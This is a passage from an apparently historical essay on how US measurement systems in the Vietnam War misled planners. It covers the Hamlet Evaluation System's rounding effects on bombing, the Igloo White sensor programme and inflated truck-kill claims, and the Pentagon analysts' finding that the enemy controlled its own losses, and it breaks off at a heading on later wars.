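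The study's estimates also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have attacked it whatever the grade, and those strikes may have worked better, so the study does not show that all bombing in South Vietnam backfired.

### How a low score led to a lower one

A single rounding error mattered mainly because its effects lasted more than three months. They lasted because the damage it caused was included in the next calculation.

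The hamlet that scored 3.49 received a C, so planners are a little more likely to bomb near it in the next quarter. If they do, a few young men might join the guerrillas, the tax collector might stop coming and the schoolteacher might leave. When the adviser honestly reports these changes, the computer calculates a lower score, perhaps 3.1, which is well below the cutoff for a B. Planners reading the new printout then have more reason to bomb than before. The hamlet that scored 3.51 has a slightly better chance of being left alone and keeping its B.

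Dell and Querubin found that hamlets that had once scored just below a rating cutoff were bombed more than those just above it until the Americans withdrew. The share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher on average.

The loop's worst feature is that it would have looked like good targeting. The hamlet had been graded as a risk, and a few months later there were more guerrillas in it. A planner who checked the grades against later events would have found that they predicted enemy activity rather well. He would have had no reason to suspect that his own strikes had helped cause the increase.

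Printing the scores to two decimal places would not have fixed this, because planners would still have sent more aircraft to places with lower scores, and the bombing would still have lowered the scores. Rounding unfairly gave similar hamlets different scores, which by accident created the comparison that exposed the problem decades later.

The system also collected the relevant facts. Its questionnaire covered guerrilla squads, taxes and schools, and whether friendly air or artillery fire had struck near people's homes. Someone in Saigon could have compared bombed hamlets with otherwise similar ones that had been spared. Dell and Querubin report that a simpler statistical comparison of that kind gives results close to theirs, although an analyst in 1971 couldn't have been sure of the result without the rounding thresholds. In Yankelovich's terms, the planners hadn't ignored what was hard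 to measure, since they had a number for security and acted on it. But apparently nobody asked how their actions affected that number.

### Whether the data were any good

Mushen and Schroden count HES among three main ways of assessing the war and judge them, taken together, highly unreliable. By the end of the war, they write, defence leaders had dismissed the whole effort as useless. Feichtinger (2022) notes in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that HES had been controversial almost from the start. In one well-known complaint, David Donovan recalled in a memoir that the advisers he saw during his tour were overworked, handed the ratings to subordinates, and raised their answers over time to show progress.

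Donovan may have been right about his own district, but the national figures don't support his last charge. Scores tended to fall between 1970 and the American withdrawal, which would be surprising if advisers everywhere were inflating them.

A more serious worry is that Dell and Querubin rely on HES for most of their evidence. An adviser who learned that his hamlet had received a C might then have noticed more Viet Cong there, or reported more to justify the bombing. The 1969 comparison can't rule this out, because planners received no grades that year. But the study also draws on records that district advisers did not compile. Military files show more American operations and more South Vietnamese deaths around bombed hamlets. In opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people just below the thresholds reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police. The South Vietnamese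 also kept HES going for a year after the Americans left, and the results for that year are similar. These checks make it unlikely that biased reporting explains the findings.

Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war's data at the Pentagon, also concluded that sources outside HES confirmed its ratings. Researchers still use the ratings. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, for instance, draws on them to explain violence against civilians, and finds that killings depended on how firmly each side controlled an area.

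Dell and Querubin also used the same data to compare the northernmost region, which the Marines commanded, with the Army's region just south of it. The Marines put small units into villages and built schools and clinics, while the Army relied on firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had better schooling and health care and suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than hamlets just across the boundary, and their residents were more likely to say they liked Americans. This evidence is weaker than the bombing results because the two services differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts. But it bears on the biggest strategic choice the United States faced in the countryside, and American headquarters had most of the data during the war.

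Komer, the pacification chief, understood the limits of HES better than most of its users. He wrote in 1970 that it allowed only indirect inferences about what rural people thought of the government or the Viet Cong. He also correctly predicted that making full use of the data "may have to be left to the academic community".

Some officers later wished they had such a system. Bithorn, an Army major who had commanded a rifle company in Afghanistan, complained that headquarters there mostly counted enemy attacks and learned little about the population. He called HES imperfect but "closer to 'the solution' than anything used in Afghanistan". It probably was a better way to learn about villages. But Bithorn also wanted commanders to use the ratings to decide where to shift their effort. Three years later, Dell and Querubin showed what had happened when commanders in Vietnam used them to decide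 where to bomb.

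## Igloo White: counting trucks through sensors

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was the network of jungle roads and paths in southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Hardly any Americans could visit it, so the US Air Force followed the traffic there mainly through microphones and vibration detectors, in a system called Igloo White. The Air Force reported its success as the number of trucks destroyed or damaged. For the dry season of 1970–71 it claimed about 20,000, more than American officials thought North Vietnam owned.

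### McNamara's barrier

Igloo White began as part of a plan to wall off South Vietnam. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, proposed a 160-mile barrier of mines, barbed wire and strong points across Vietnam and Laos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the barrier would take six or seven divisions and up to four years. The senior commanders in the Pacific opposed it too.

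McNamara then turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government. In August they reported that bombing the North had not measurably affected Hanoi's ability to fight in the South, and they proposed a barrier that relied partly on mines and sensors dropped from aircraft. They thought it could be ready in about a year. In September, before the Chiefs had sent their evaluation, McNamara appointed a general to build it.

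Westmoreland called the plan "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical". He objected mainly that a fence stops nobody unless troops cover it with fire, which might tie down a battalion every mile or so. The part inside Vietnam, nicknamed the McNamara Line, never got a proper test. The Marines started building it in the summer of 1967, but in January 1968 the military took the line's sensors to defend the besieged base at Khe Sanh. Even the Marines admitted that the sensors tracked the enemy very well there, but work on the line never resumed.

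The part in Laos survived under the Air Force, which had been among the plan's strongest opponents. McNamara left office in February 1968, before the Air Force made any of its big claims about trucks. He was responsible for the system, but not for how the Air Force later used it to measure success.

### From a sensor to a strike

Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, in strings of five or six so that at least three in each would survive. Some hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up sound. Others stuck in the ground like darts and detected vibration. When a convoy drove past, the sensors went off one after another, and the timing showed its direction and speed.

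The signals were too weak to reach a ground station, so relay aircraft circled overhead day and night and passed them to Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. Two IBM 360-65 computers there, the most powerful then available, matched each signal to the position of its sensor. Analysts at screens worked out where the trucks were going and when they would arrive. Strike aircraft could sometimes get there in five minutes.

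Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, also set off the vibration sensors. Placing sensors in a string gave some protection against these false alarms, because a frog was unlikely to set off several in order at the speed of a truck.

The sensors could locate a convoy only roughly, so aircraft bombed the zone where the trucks were supposed to be. "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground," Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971. In one programme, Commando Bolt, fighter-bombers usually dropped cluster bombs from 15,000 feet on points that the computer predicted trucks would reach. A once-secret study by the Air Force's Project CHECO (2020), written soon after the 1970–71 campaign and posted online decades later, reports that weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of these attacks on trucks. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty,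 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, quotes General Alton Slay as doubting that anyone could prove they had "killed a single truck".

This blind bombing produced very few of the inflated claims. From October 1970 to April 1971, Commando Bolt crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes on moving targets. About 60 percent of the season's claims came from AC-130 gunships, converted transport planes with side-firing guns. Their crews mostly used the planes' own infrared sensors and low-light television to find trucks. They could usually see the truck they were shooting at but couldn't tell whether the damage was permanent.

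### When a truck counted as destroyed

During the 1970–71 season, AC-130 crews counted a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre shell hit it directly, whether or not it burned or exploded, and as damaged if the shell landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered this rule. Project CHECO calls its adoption inexplicable, but the crews had a reason for it. Air Force estimates suggested that a direct hit from their new incendiary ammunition would wreck a truck and that fragments would do considerable damage from 10 to 30 feet away.

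Near the end of the season, the Air Force finally tested the rule by having gunships fire at American trucks at Bien Hoa, a base near Saigon. The near misses did little except flatten tyres. Some direct hits caused only minor damage that a mechanic could easily repair. The Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign from Saigon, then told crews to count a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or caught fire. It left the season's official claims as they were but estimated what the gunships would have reported under the new rule:

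| AC-130 claims, 1970–71 | Original rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 10,112 | 4,595 |
| Damaged | 2,629 | 6,137 |
| Total | 12,741 | 10,732 |

The number destroyed fell by more than half, but the total fell by only 16 percent, because most of the trucks no longer counted as destroyed were counted as damaged instead. An official who saw only the usual combined figure, "destroyed or damaged", would hardly have noticed the correction. Even the new rule was generous, because the test showed that a truck could burn for some time without being a total loss, and the North Vietnamese could strip a wreck for parts.

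The Air Force could have found a warning in its own reports before the test. In 1969–70 crews reported about 10,000 trucks hit and 22,000 fires and explosions. The next year they reported twice as many trucks hit but only 16,000 fires and explosions, so the number per truck fell from 2.2 to 0.8. The mismatch resembles the one between bodies and weapons in Speedy Express, except that here the cause was a definition, which crews could have followed honestly.

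### Checking the claims

The Air Force also tried to confirm truck kills with photographs. Between December 1969 and June 1970, units asked for photographs of 4,747 claimed kills. The reconnaissance wing got good pictures of most of the sites but confirmed only 171 kills, under 4 percent of those claimed. Its commander acknowledged that some of the coordinates were wrong and that the enemy dragged wrecks under the trees, but he still thought his wing should have confirmed many more.

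The sensors also provided a check on the truck claims. Trucks destroyed in Laos could not return to North Vietnam, so losses should show up as a gap between the number of trucks entering and the number returning. In the sensor data for 1969–70, that gap was at most 2,100, compared with about 10,000 claims. The Seventh Air Force replied that the sensors missed much of the traffic on unwatched roads. That was true, but the Air Force used the same sensors to estimate how few supplies were getting through. Project CHECO points out that if the sensors were too poor to cast doubt on the truck claims, those estimates were doubtful too.

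The claims for 1970–71 were even harder to believe. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote that the Air Force's total for the past year "greatly exceeds" the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The comparison was embarrassing, but it did not quite refute the total, because a country that keeps importing trucks can lose more in a year than it owns on any one day. Crews could also hit the same truck several times if it was repaired after each strike.

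A better test is whether North Vietnam could have replaced such losses. In *Laotian Logistics and the Intelligence Community* (Smith, 1971), a set of White House papers, K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff noted that the trail needed about 2,500 trucks to operate. At the Air Force's claimed kill rate, the enemy would have been replacing the entire fleet about every three weeks. Even if mechanics could return three-quarters of the damaged trucks to service, as Smith and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assumed, the enemy would have had to replace the fleet three times that season. Yet Hanoi asked its allies for only 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the following year, not all of them for Laos.

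### What a discount can repair

Few officials took the claims at face value. According to the Senate staff, most, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 percent. The CIA and the DIA used a formula that cut the claims by 75 percent. The table applies both discounts to the rounded claims and compares the results with the sensors' estimate of how many trucks entered Laos and didn't return.

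| Dry season | Claimed destroyed or damaged | Less 30% | Less 75% | Trucks that didn't return, by sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 | – |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 | at most 2,100 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 | about 6,000 |

(The last figure includes 1,500 trucks that analysts added for undetected entries and for losses from the stock already in Laos.)

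The 75 percent discount comes surprisingly close to the sensor estimates, although Air & Space Forces Magazine calls it arbitrary. A fixed discount corrects the total well if crews exaggerate by the same proportion every year. Anyone estimating how many trucks the enemy had left was much better off with the discounted figure of 5,000 than with 20,000.

But a fixed percentage discount doesn't change the ratio between years. Claims doubled from 1969–70 to 1970–71 with or without it. Part of that increase was real, because the Air Force had more and better gunships, but part came from the looser rule, and the discount can't separate the two.

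The same problem affects comparisons between aircraft. Under the original rule, AC-130s destroyed about 7.7 trucks per sortie, while the B-57G, a night bomber, destroyed about 2.2. Cutting both figures by 75 percent leaves the gunship's rate 3.5 times the bomber's. The new rule cuts the gunship's figure to 3.5 trucks per sortie, 1.6 times the bomber's 2.2. Nobody tested the B-57G's claims in the same way, so the real ratio is unknown. The afternoon's test at Bien Hoa would have helped a general decide which aircraft to buy more than any percentage cut to the claims.

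The CIA knew that its own estimates had similar weaknesses. *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), a CIA memorandum for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned that pilots' reports were bound to contain large errors. It added that the methods for converting them into tons of lost supplies rested on "questionable, though necessarily arbitrary" assumptions. The CIA was also taking Yankelovich's second step, giving an arbitrary value to something it could not easily measure, but it told Kissinger so.

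### Mark's defence of the claims

Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, thinks the sceptics went too far. He found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He says there is no "gross discrepancy" that would discredit the claims from the start, but that the match doesn't prove them.

His argument is stronger than it first appears, because he compares imports only with trucks claimed destroyed, not damaged. Crews claimed 6,428 destroyed in 1969–70, close to Nalty's estimate that North Vietnam imported just under 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. The original claim of 16,226 for 1970–71 looks far too high, but the new gunship rule cuts it to about 11,000, and North Vietnam's truck orders rose in 1971.

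Still, imports are a weak test. North Vietnam also needed trucks at home, and trucks on jungle roads wear out even when they aren't bombed. If the claims were right, bombing in Laos alone would have used up roughly all the trucks the country imported. Nalty also attributes the large orders of 1971 to Hanoi's preparations to invade the South. Its total imports nearly tripled that year, far more than it needed to replace losses on the trail. The true loss in 1970–71 was probably much closer to 6,000 trucks than to 20,000. That was serious damage, and Project CHECO reports that Hanoi's request for new trucks was a record.

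The CIA's scepticism also deserves some scepticism, since strictness about evidence had just misled its analysts over the arms shipped through Sihanoukville.

### The supplies that got through

The Air Force attacked trucks to keep supplies from reaching the South, so the amount that got through seems a much better measure than the number of trucks destroyed. The Air Force estimated that amount too. It calculated that between October 1970 and April 1971, 60,518 tons entered the trail and 7,070 tons, or 12 percent, came out at the other end. The year before, about a third had come out.

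To get the second figure, analysts counted the trucks that passed sensors near the exits, subtracted those that crews claimed to have destroyed between the sensors and the border, and added a small amount for river traffic. This was the better measure, but it still relied on the less reliable kill claims. Every false kill in that stretch made the blockade look more effective, as did roads without sensors. Rivers made up less than 1 percent of the total, though the enemy had hundreds of boats. Around Chavane, near the South Vietnamese border, analysts counted about 5,000 more tons going in than coming out. If most of that was in storage, the enemy had far more than 7,070 tons within reach of the South.

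Thomas Thayer, the Pentagon analyst, later suggested that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. His estimate and the Air Force's may not cover the same years, but they are so far apart that neither deserves much trust.

Even an exact tonnage would have meant little unless analysts knew how much the enemy needed. In March 1971 the CIA told the White House that enough ammunition was moving to sustain a "hot war", while the DIA said that only about a fifth as much had got through as a year earlier. Neither agency had said how many tons a hot war took. Smith complained that both could be right and called the episode part of a "continuous intelligence scandal".

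The Joint Chiefs later tried to answer his question. They estimated that about a quarter of the year's supplies would reach the South or sit in southern Laos ready to go there. They concluded that this was enough for the enemy to keep fighting at the current level almost indefinitely, and perhaps to mount a limited offensive. The enemy could also choose when to fight, so he could wait when supplies ran short. By this measure, the war's best season of truck killing had limited Hanoi's options but had not come close to stopping it. The Chiefs' estimate was uncertain, but unlike the number of burnt trucks, it addressed the right question.

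### Roads without sensors

North Vietnamese troops knew about the sensors and tried to fool them. They drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse the chemical detectors meant to detect people. Nalty thinks they may also have played recordings of truck noises. A successful decoy made traffic look heavier than it was and drew bombs onto empty jungle.

Unwatched roads were a bigger problem. In April 1971 the Seventh Air Force reported that sensor strings covered only 3.5 percent of the roads in Laos that trucks could use. One string could count everything that passed along a road, so the strings didn't need to cover every mile. But they couldn't count trucks on a road that nobody had found, and the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road every day.

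The Air Force had plenty of warning that its counts were incomplete. In June 1970 it wrote that it was missing a substantial part of the traffic. In February 1971 MACV noted that sensors on the main road into Cambodia had detected 11 vehicles in total, and suspected that the enemy was using a river instead. South Vietnamese troops attacked part of the trail that same month and found many more roads than anyone had expected, some of them invisible from the air.

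On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come down the whole trail without setting off an alarm that anyone recognised. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how his analysts had missed "so many of the enemy tanks, trucks, and artillery". One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, answered that much of it had probably come "by motorable routes that we don't know about". He wrote that the mistake was to assume the sensors covered the road network well enough to treat a road with no recorded traffic as empty, and he did not blame the sensors themselves.

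Sturdevant thought that a system able to detect such a build-up would have been far too expensive and led to far too many deaths. That was probably right, but the Air Force could have printed a rough estimate of sensor coverage beside every traffic figure at almost no expense.

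## Pentagon analysts whose figures showed the strategy failing

In the spring of 1967, civilian analysts in McNamara's Pentagon counted which side had started the fighting in 56 battles and concluded that more American troops could not wear the enemy down. McNamara largely agreed, but the war of attrition went on. This is the strongest case against the usual story that McNamara trusted misleading numbers.

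### The Systems Analysis office and its monthly report

Alain Enthoven, an economist, headed the Systems Analysis office. He had joined RAND in 1956 and became an assistant secretary of defense in July 1965, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). His staff commanded no troops, so they had less reason than MACV to make the war look successful. But they weren't neutral, because part of their job was to question the military's requests for more men.

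From January 1967 to January 1972 the office published fifty issues of the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. Thomas Thayer, who directed its Southeast Asia division, later collected every article in the twelve volumes of *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975). He writes in the introduction that about 350 copies a month went to military commands, the State Department, the CIA and the White House, among others. Each issue carried a first-page warning that it did not necessarily reflect McNamara's views.

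The analysts asked readers to point out errors and printed many of the rebuttals. An officer who disagreed with an article on artillery fire could see his objections in print a month later, often with a reply. People in Washington had no similar way to dispute a body count. In a 1968 survey, 52 of 55 recipients called the analysts' report useful. Critics complained that it left "distorted impressions" and that its wide circulation implied McNamara had accepted it.

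### Who started the fights

In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for at least 84,000 more troops, and ideally about 200,000, on top of the roughly 480,000 that Washington had already approved. The Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments* reprints two memoranda that Enthoven prepared in response, dated 1 and 4 May.

The second points out that MACV had admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse to fight when he wanted to. But MACV had ignored this in working out how many troops it needed. Enthoven's staff therefore took detailed accounts of 56 fights in 1966, all involving at least a platoon, and sorted them by how they began:

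| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked Americans as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
| Enemy attacked a fixed American position | 17 | 30% |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 | 23% |
| Americans came upon a dug-in enemy who surprised them | 7 | 12.5% |
| Americans attacked a dug-in enemy they knew about | 3 | 5% |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 9% |
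| Both sides met by chance | 4 | 7% |

The enemy attacked first in 37 of the 56 fights and had the advantage of surprise in another seven. The Americans ambushed the enemy or knew his position before attacking in only eight.

This matters because the case for more troops assumed that Americans decided how much fighting there was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy loses 800 men a month in fights he starts and 200 in fights the Americans start. If the American force and the number of fights it starts both grow by half, enemy losses in those fights rise to 300 and his total losses to 1,100. He can then make an eighth fewer attacks, which cuts his losses in the fights he starts to 700 and returns his total to 1,000, the same as before the Americans sent more men.

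An enemy who starts most of the fights can therefore keep his losses below the crossover point by attacking less often. Enthoven concluded that the size of the American force had little effect on enemy losses, and he was surprised that MACV had ignored this kind of information.

The evidence was decent but not overwhelming. Fifty-six fights is a small sample, and it included only fights that somebody had thought worth describing in detail. The analysts also read commanders' reports on 77 operations, which listed 9,458 enemy dead and captured. The reports made clear who had sought the fight for only about a third of these losses, and 62 percent of that third came in fights the enemy had sought. An Army study of other battles found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them. In his memorandum of 1 May, Enthoven went further than his own table, writing that the enemy began the shooting in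 over 90 percent of company-sized fights. That may be true of larger fights, but the 56 cases don't show it.

### The enemy's losses under each troop request

Enthoven's staff also calculated what Westmoreland would achieve if they were wrong and more troops did produce more enemy losses. MACV and the intelligence agencies agreed that the enemy could replace about 3,265 men a week indefinitely. The analysts projected his weekly losses at two rates, the unusually high one of early 1967 and the average for 1966:

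| American force in Vietnam | Weekly enemy losses at the early 1967 rate | At the 1966 rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 480,000 (already approved) | 3,188 | 2,121 |
| About 560,000 (minimum request) | 3,404 | 2,265 |
| About 676,000 (full request) | 3,696 | 2,460 |

At the 1966 rate, even the full request would leave enemy losses about 800 a week below what the enemy could replace. At the higher rate, the full request would push losses past the crossover point by 431 a week. At that pace, an enemy force of the size MACV reported would last more than thirteen years, and one of the size the CIA estimated would last more than twenty. With the minimum request, even a force of the size MACV reported would last about forty years.

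These projections use the body count, so they probably overstate enemy losses. That strengthens the analysts' conclusion that the strategy would fail, because they reached it even with losses that high. They also noted that American forces had grown by 23 percent during 1966 while enemy losses had grown by 13 percent.

Enthoven then told McNamara that he worried much less about MACV's poor analysis than about the strategy as a whole. The United States was fighting Vietnamese nationalism, he wrote, and would succeed only if South Vietnam developed an equally strong nationalism of its own. He described the war as a race between building a nation in South Vietnam and losing public support in the United States, and thought that sending more American troops would slow the nation-building and speed up the loss of support.

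In this memorandum, McNamara's chief "whiz kid" centred his argument on morale and support, although the usual view is that the whiz kids emphasised countable things over both. Oxford University Press repeats that view on its blog, in the introduction to an interview about the war's metrics.

His staff could also be careless with figures. They argued in an appendix that the United States needed 28 fewer battalions than it had already approved. They had noticed that 46 American and allied battalions, on operations prompted by good intelligence, were holding off 151 enemy battalions, and concluded that one battalion was enough for every three of the enemy's. But the enemy's lack of success in 1966 doesn't show that 46 was the right number, or that the other battalions weren't needed. The analysts conceded that events in the field would have to confirm the ratio.

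### Disputes over who had the initiative

The analysts returned to the question in September 1968 with thirty months of data. They reasoned that deaths on both sides should rise and fall with allied operations if the Americans and their allies controlled the fighting, and with enemy attacks if the enemy did.

Enemy deaths had a correlation of 0.91 with enemy attacks, where 1 is a perfect correlation. American deaths had a correlation of 0.93 with those attacks. The number of large allied operations had almost no relation to enemy deaths, but the number of days allied battalions spent on operations had a moderate one. The pattern didn't hold at all in one of the country's four military regions.

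The correlation with American deaths is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the body count. But the data included the Tet Offensive and the heavy fighting that followed, when both attacks and deaths were extremely numerous. A few such months alone can produce much of a high correlation.

The Army staff sent two objections, which Thayer reprints. One was that the study compared unlike things, because an allied operation counted once whether it led to one fight or a dozen, while each enemy attack was by definition a fight. This serious flaw would tend to make allied operations look less important than they were. The analysts had partly answered this objection in their original article. The reporting system credited every fight during a large allied operation to the allies, whoever had started it, so it also hid some of the enemy's initiative.

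The Army also objected that a side that uses its freedom of action mainly to avoid battle isn't dominating anything. If the guerrillas had to hide to survive, the Army argued, the Americans must be winning. The analysts replied that this was true of a conventional war like Korea, but that in Vietnam the enemy only had to outlast American patience.

The enemy could apparently avoid big battles without losing his hold on the villages, so the Army seems to have been wrong. In late 1966 the enemy made fewer than half as many large attacks as in the previous six months, but nearly three times as many small ones. In the northernmost region, where the Marines were fighting, fewer people lived in areas rated secure at the end of the year than at the start.

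Enthoven had expected the enemy to hold their losses to about 2,000 a week and wait. Instead the communists attacked everywhere at Tet, and in the first half of 1968 they lost men at more than three times that rate. His forecast was wrong, but events supported his reasoning that the enemy could control their own losses. In July communist deaths fell sharply even though allied operations continued at a very high level.

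### What bombing did to the flow of supplies

The 1966 Jason report that led to the sensor barrier had similarly found that bombing the North had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's support for the fighting in the South. *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study, quotes the Pentagon Papers' judgment that the Jason report had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara.

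The Jasons reported soon after a seemingly very successful test of the bombing. In June 1966, American aircraft began attacking North Vietnam's oil depots. The Pentagon Papers record that an Air Force general in Saigon called the first raid the most important strike of the war. Within a month, the attacks had reportedly destroyed 70 percent of the country's bulk oil storage capacity.

As far as anyone knows, that figure was accurate, but North Vietnam could fuel its trucks without the storage tanks. Tankers unloaded onto barges offshore, more oil arrived in drums, and the North Vietnamese scattered the drums around the country. By September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the attacks had failed. The CIA had predicted in early June that Hanoi could keep sending men and supplies south without the depots.

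The Jasons studied the bombing again in 1967 and again found "no measurable effect". That finding can simply mean that the measurements were poor, and the scientists couldn't observe how much Hanoi would have sent without the bombing. But they also found that the flow had greatly increased since the bombing began, which they thought reflected "Hanoi's intentions rather than capabilities". Enthoven wrote something similar about the ground war. In both cases the Americans were measuring their own effort, while the result depended mostly on what Hanoi decided.

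The bombing didn't stop the war, but the Senate study found that it had punished North Vietnam heavily for supporting the war, one of five aims that officials had set for the bombing at various times.

### What McNamara knew and what he said

McNamara's doubts began well before either set of findings. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) opens with a White House meeting on 18 December 1965, at which Johnson asked whether "no matter what we do in the military field there is no sure victory". McNamara answered, "That's right. We have been too optimistic." At about that time, McNamara told Johnson that even with the deployments he was recommending, there was about a 50 percent chance that the war would have reached only a stand-off by early 1967. *McNamara in Crisis*, a chapter that draws on the diary of his aide John McNaughton, reports that by February 1966 McNamara was contrasting Kennedy's Vietnam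 policy with Johnson's.

McNamara's *Actions Recommended for Vietnam* (1966), the October memorandum in which he told Johnson that the enemy could replace its losses, was more pessimistic. He saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He thought the enemy had given up on a quick military victory and adopted a strategy of keeping the Americans busy and waiting them out. Seven months later, Enthoven attributed the same strategy to Hanoi.

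So Enthoven told McNamara little that was new when he brought his case to McNamara's office on 1 May 1967. McNamara already had McNaughton drafting a memorandum to the president, dated 19 May, that made the same basic political arguments. The Pentagon Papers say that Enthoven's "hard" data was the kind McNamara understood and appreciated, and that it supported most of what he already believed. McNamara asked Enthoven for more detail on how the enemy controlled its own losses.

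The analysis probably helped McNamara resist the full request for 200,000 men. But the number sent seems to have depended more on how many soldiers the services could find without calling up the reserves, which Johnson's administration was anxious to avoid. That figure, about 60,000, came up again when McNamara went to Saigon in July to negotiate. The Pentagon Papers title their account of the result "The Compromise--Slightly More of the Same".

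*McNamara at War*, a 2025 biography by William and Philip Taubman, draws on letters and diaries that earlier writers hadn't seen. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, McNamara concluded in late 1965 that the war was unwinnable, but in public he went on citing misleading statistics to show that it was going well. The Spectator's *Did Robert McNamara know Vietnam was unwinnable?* quotes his remark to an aide that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it".

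McNamara wasn't always misleading, though. In January 1967 he told two Senate committees that he didn't believe the bombing had significantly reduced the flow of men and supplies to the South, or that any bombing he could contemplate would.

### Officers who noticed, and officers who were pleased

The central idea in Enthoven's analysis came from the field. Senior officers had often remarked that they couldn't find the enemy when he didn't want to fight. In October 1965 General William DePuy told McNamara in a briefing that the more search-and-destroy operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight. The analysts added a count that showed how widespread the pattern was, and concluded that it undermined the request for more troops.

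The analysts also used situated judgment on Operation Fairfax, in which American battalions helped secure the area around Saigon. They reported that the Americans had made many friends, that the South Vietnamese troops looked worse by comparison, and that the people were reserving judgment until they knew the Viet Cong had gone for good. These observations explained better than a body count why the Americans couldn't leave.

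But people with direct knowledge were often as optimistic as those who relied on the charts. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon, predicted "sensational military gains in 1967". At the end of that year, about a month before the Tet Offensive began, an official assessment in the Pentagon Papers described the enemy as driven to "desperation tactics" and meeting only failure.

In November 1966 DePuy took charge of Operation Attleboro, a search for a Viet Cong division near the Cambodian border. The Americans flew over 1,600 sorties, dropped 12,000 tons of bombs and fired 14,000 artillery rounds in a single day. According to Daddis, DePuy found the results extremely satisfying. He had understood a year earlier that such success would teach the enemy to stay away, but a commander who has just driven off an enemy division naturally feels that he is winning.

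So neither figures nor field experience was reliably better. A commander could see how the enemy in front of him behaved, but he had no special knowledge of how many men Hanoi could send or how long American voters would wait. The most useful work came from analysts who checked whether observations from the field held elsewhere.

### Three explanations of the failure

The memoranda of 1966 and 1967 don't fit the familiar explanation that McNamara trusted numbers too much, though the Danang briefing and other stories from the early years fit it fairly well. Time's *Pentagon Papers*, written when the documents leaked, blamed his "bloodless passion for systems management" for blinding him to spirit and motivation until the human cost had far outgrown anything the war could achieve. The "until" is a large qualification, since he was warning Johnson about enemy morale years before the war ended.

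The Taubmans argue that McNamara read the evidence correctly but stayed loyal to the president. According to a review in Alta, they emphasize his shock at Kennedy's assassination and his susceptibility to Johnson's charm and coercion. Loyalty explains the gap between what he wrote and what he said better than anything about statistics does, but the Taubmans probably make his private view too definite. He gave even odds of a stand-off, so he didn't know that the war was unwinnable, and in 1966 he still recommended more troops and the attacks on the oil depots. He seems to have doubted that the war could succeed while hoping that the next step might at least bring Hanoi to negotiate. If so, he failed to act on his doubts, and more or better figures would not have changed that.

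Daddis, who looks at the military, rejects the claim that the Army simply used body counts. War on the Rocks, drawing on his work, reports that MACV collected more than 180 metrics, and the History News Network notes that these eventually included the attitudes of rural people. But nobody could say which metrics mattered. Daddis points out that commanders in Normandy in 1944 counted captured ground and dead Germans, and both led to victory. In Vietnam, one figure could rise while another fell, and MACV had no agreed way to tell which was the better guide.

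This is the best account of why good analysis had so little effect. An article showing that the enemy controlled his own losses went out to 350 readers among dozens of other articles, and nobody had decided beforehand what finding would count as proof that the strategy had failed. The military did have a theory, though, which was Westmoreland's theory of attrition. It depended on an assumption about who started the fights, and MACV had the reports needed to check it. Enthoven's staff checked it two years after the build-up began, using 56 cases and a simple table.

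### Whether the fallacy is well named

At least after 1965, McNamara didn't take the last two of Yankelovich's four steps, which are to presume that what can't be measured is unimportant and then to say that it doesn't exist. He wrote to the president about enemy morale, called pacification a bad disappointment, and listened to an analyst who wanted to talk about nationalism.

The name is fairer as a description of the system McNamara built and of how he spoke in public. For years he had rewarded people who answered him in figures. When he defended the war with statistics he no longer believed in, he encouraged Congress and the public to make the error now named after him. They had no access to the memoranda and could judge the war only by the numbers he gave them.

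## Later wars: Afghanistan's assessments and Ukraine's points for verified kills

Later wars show the limits of two seemingly obvious remedies for what went wrong in Vietnam, teaching officers about the mistakes and demanding proof of claims. The American military had Vietnam to learn from when it went to Afghanistan, but its commanders there kept changing how they assessed the war and never settled on a method. Ukraine has gone much further in demanding proof. Since 2024 it has given its drone units points for hits shown on video, which the units exchange for equipment. The videos make it much harder to invent a kill, but they can't show whether the crews are attacking the right targets.

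### Five versions in five years

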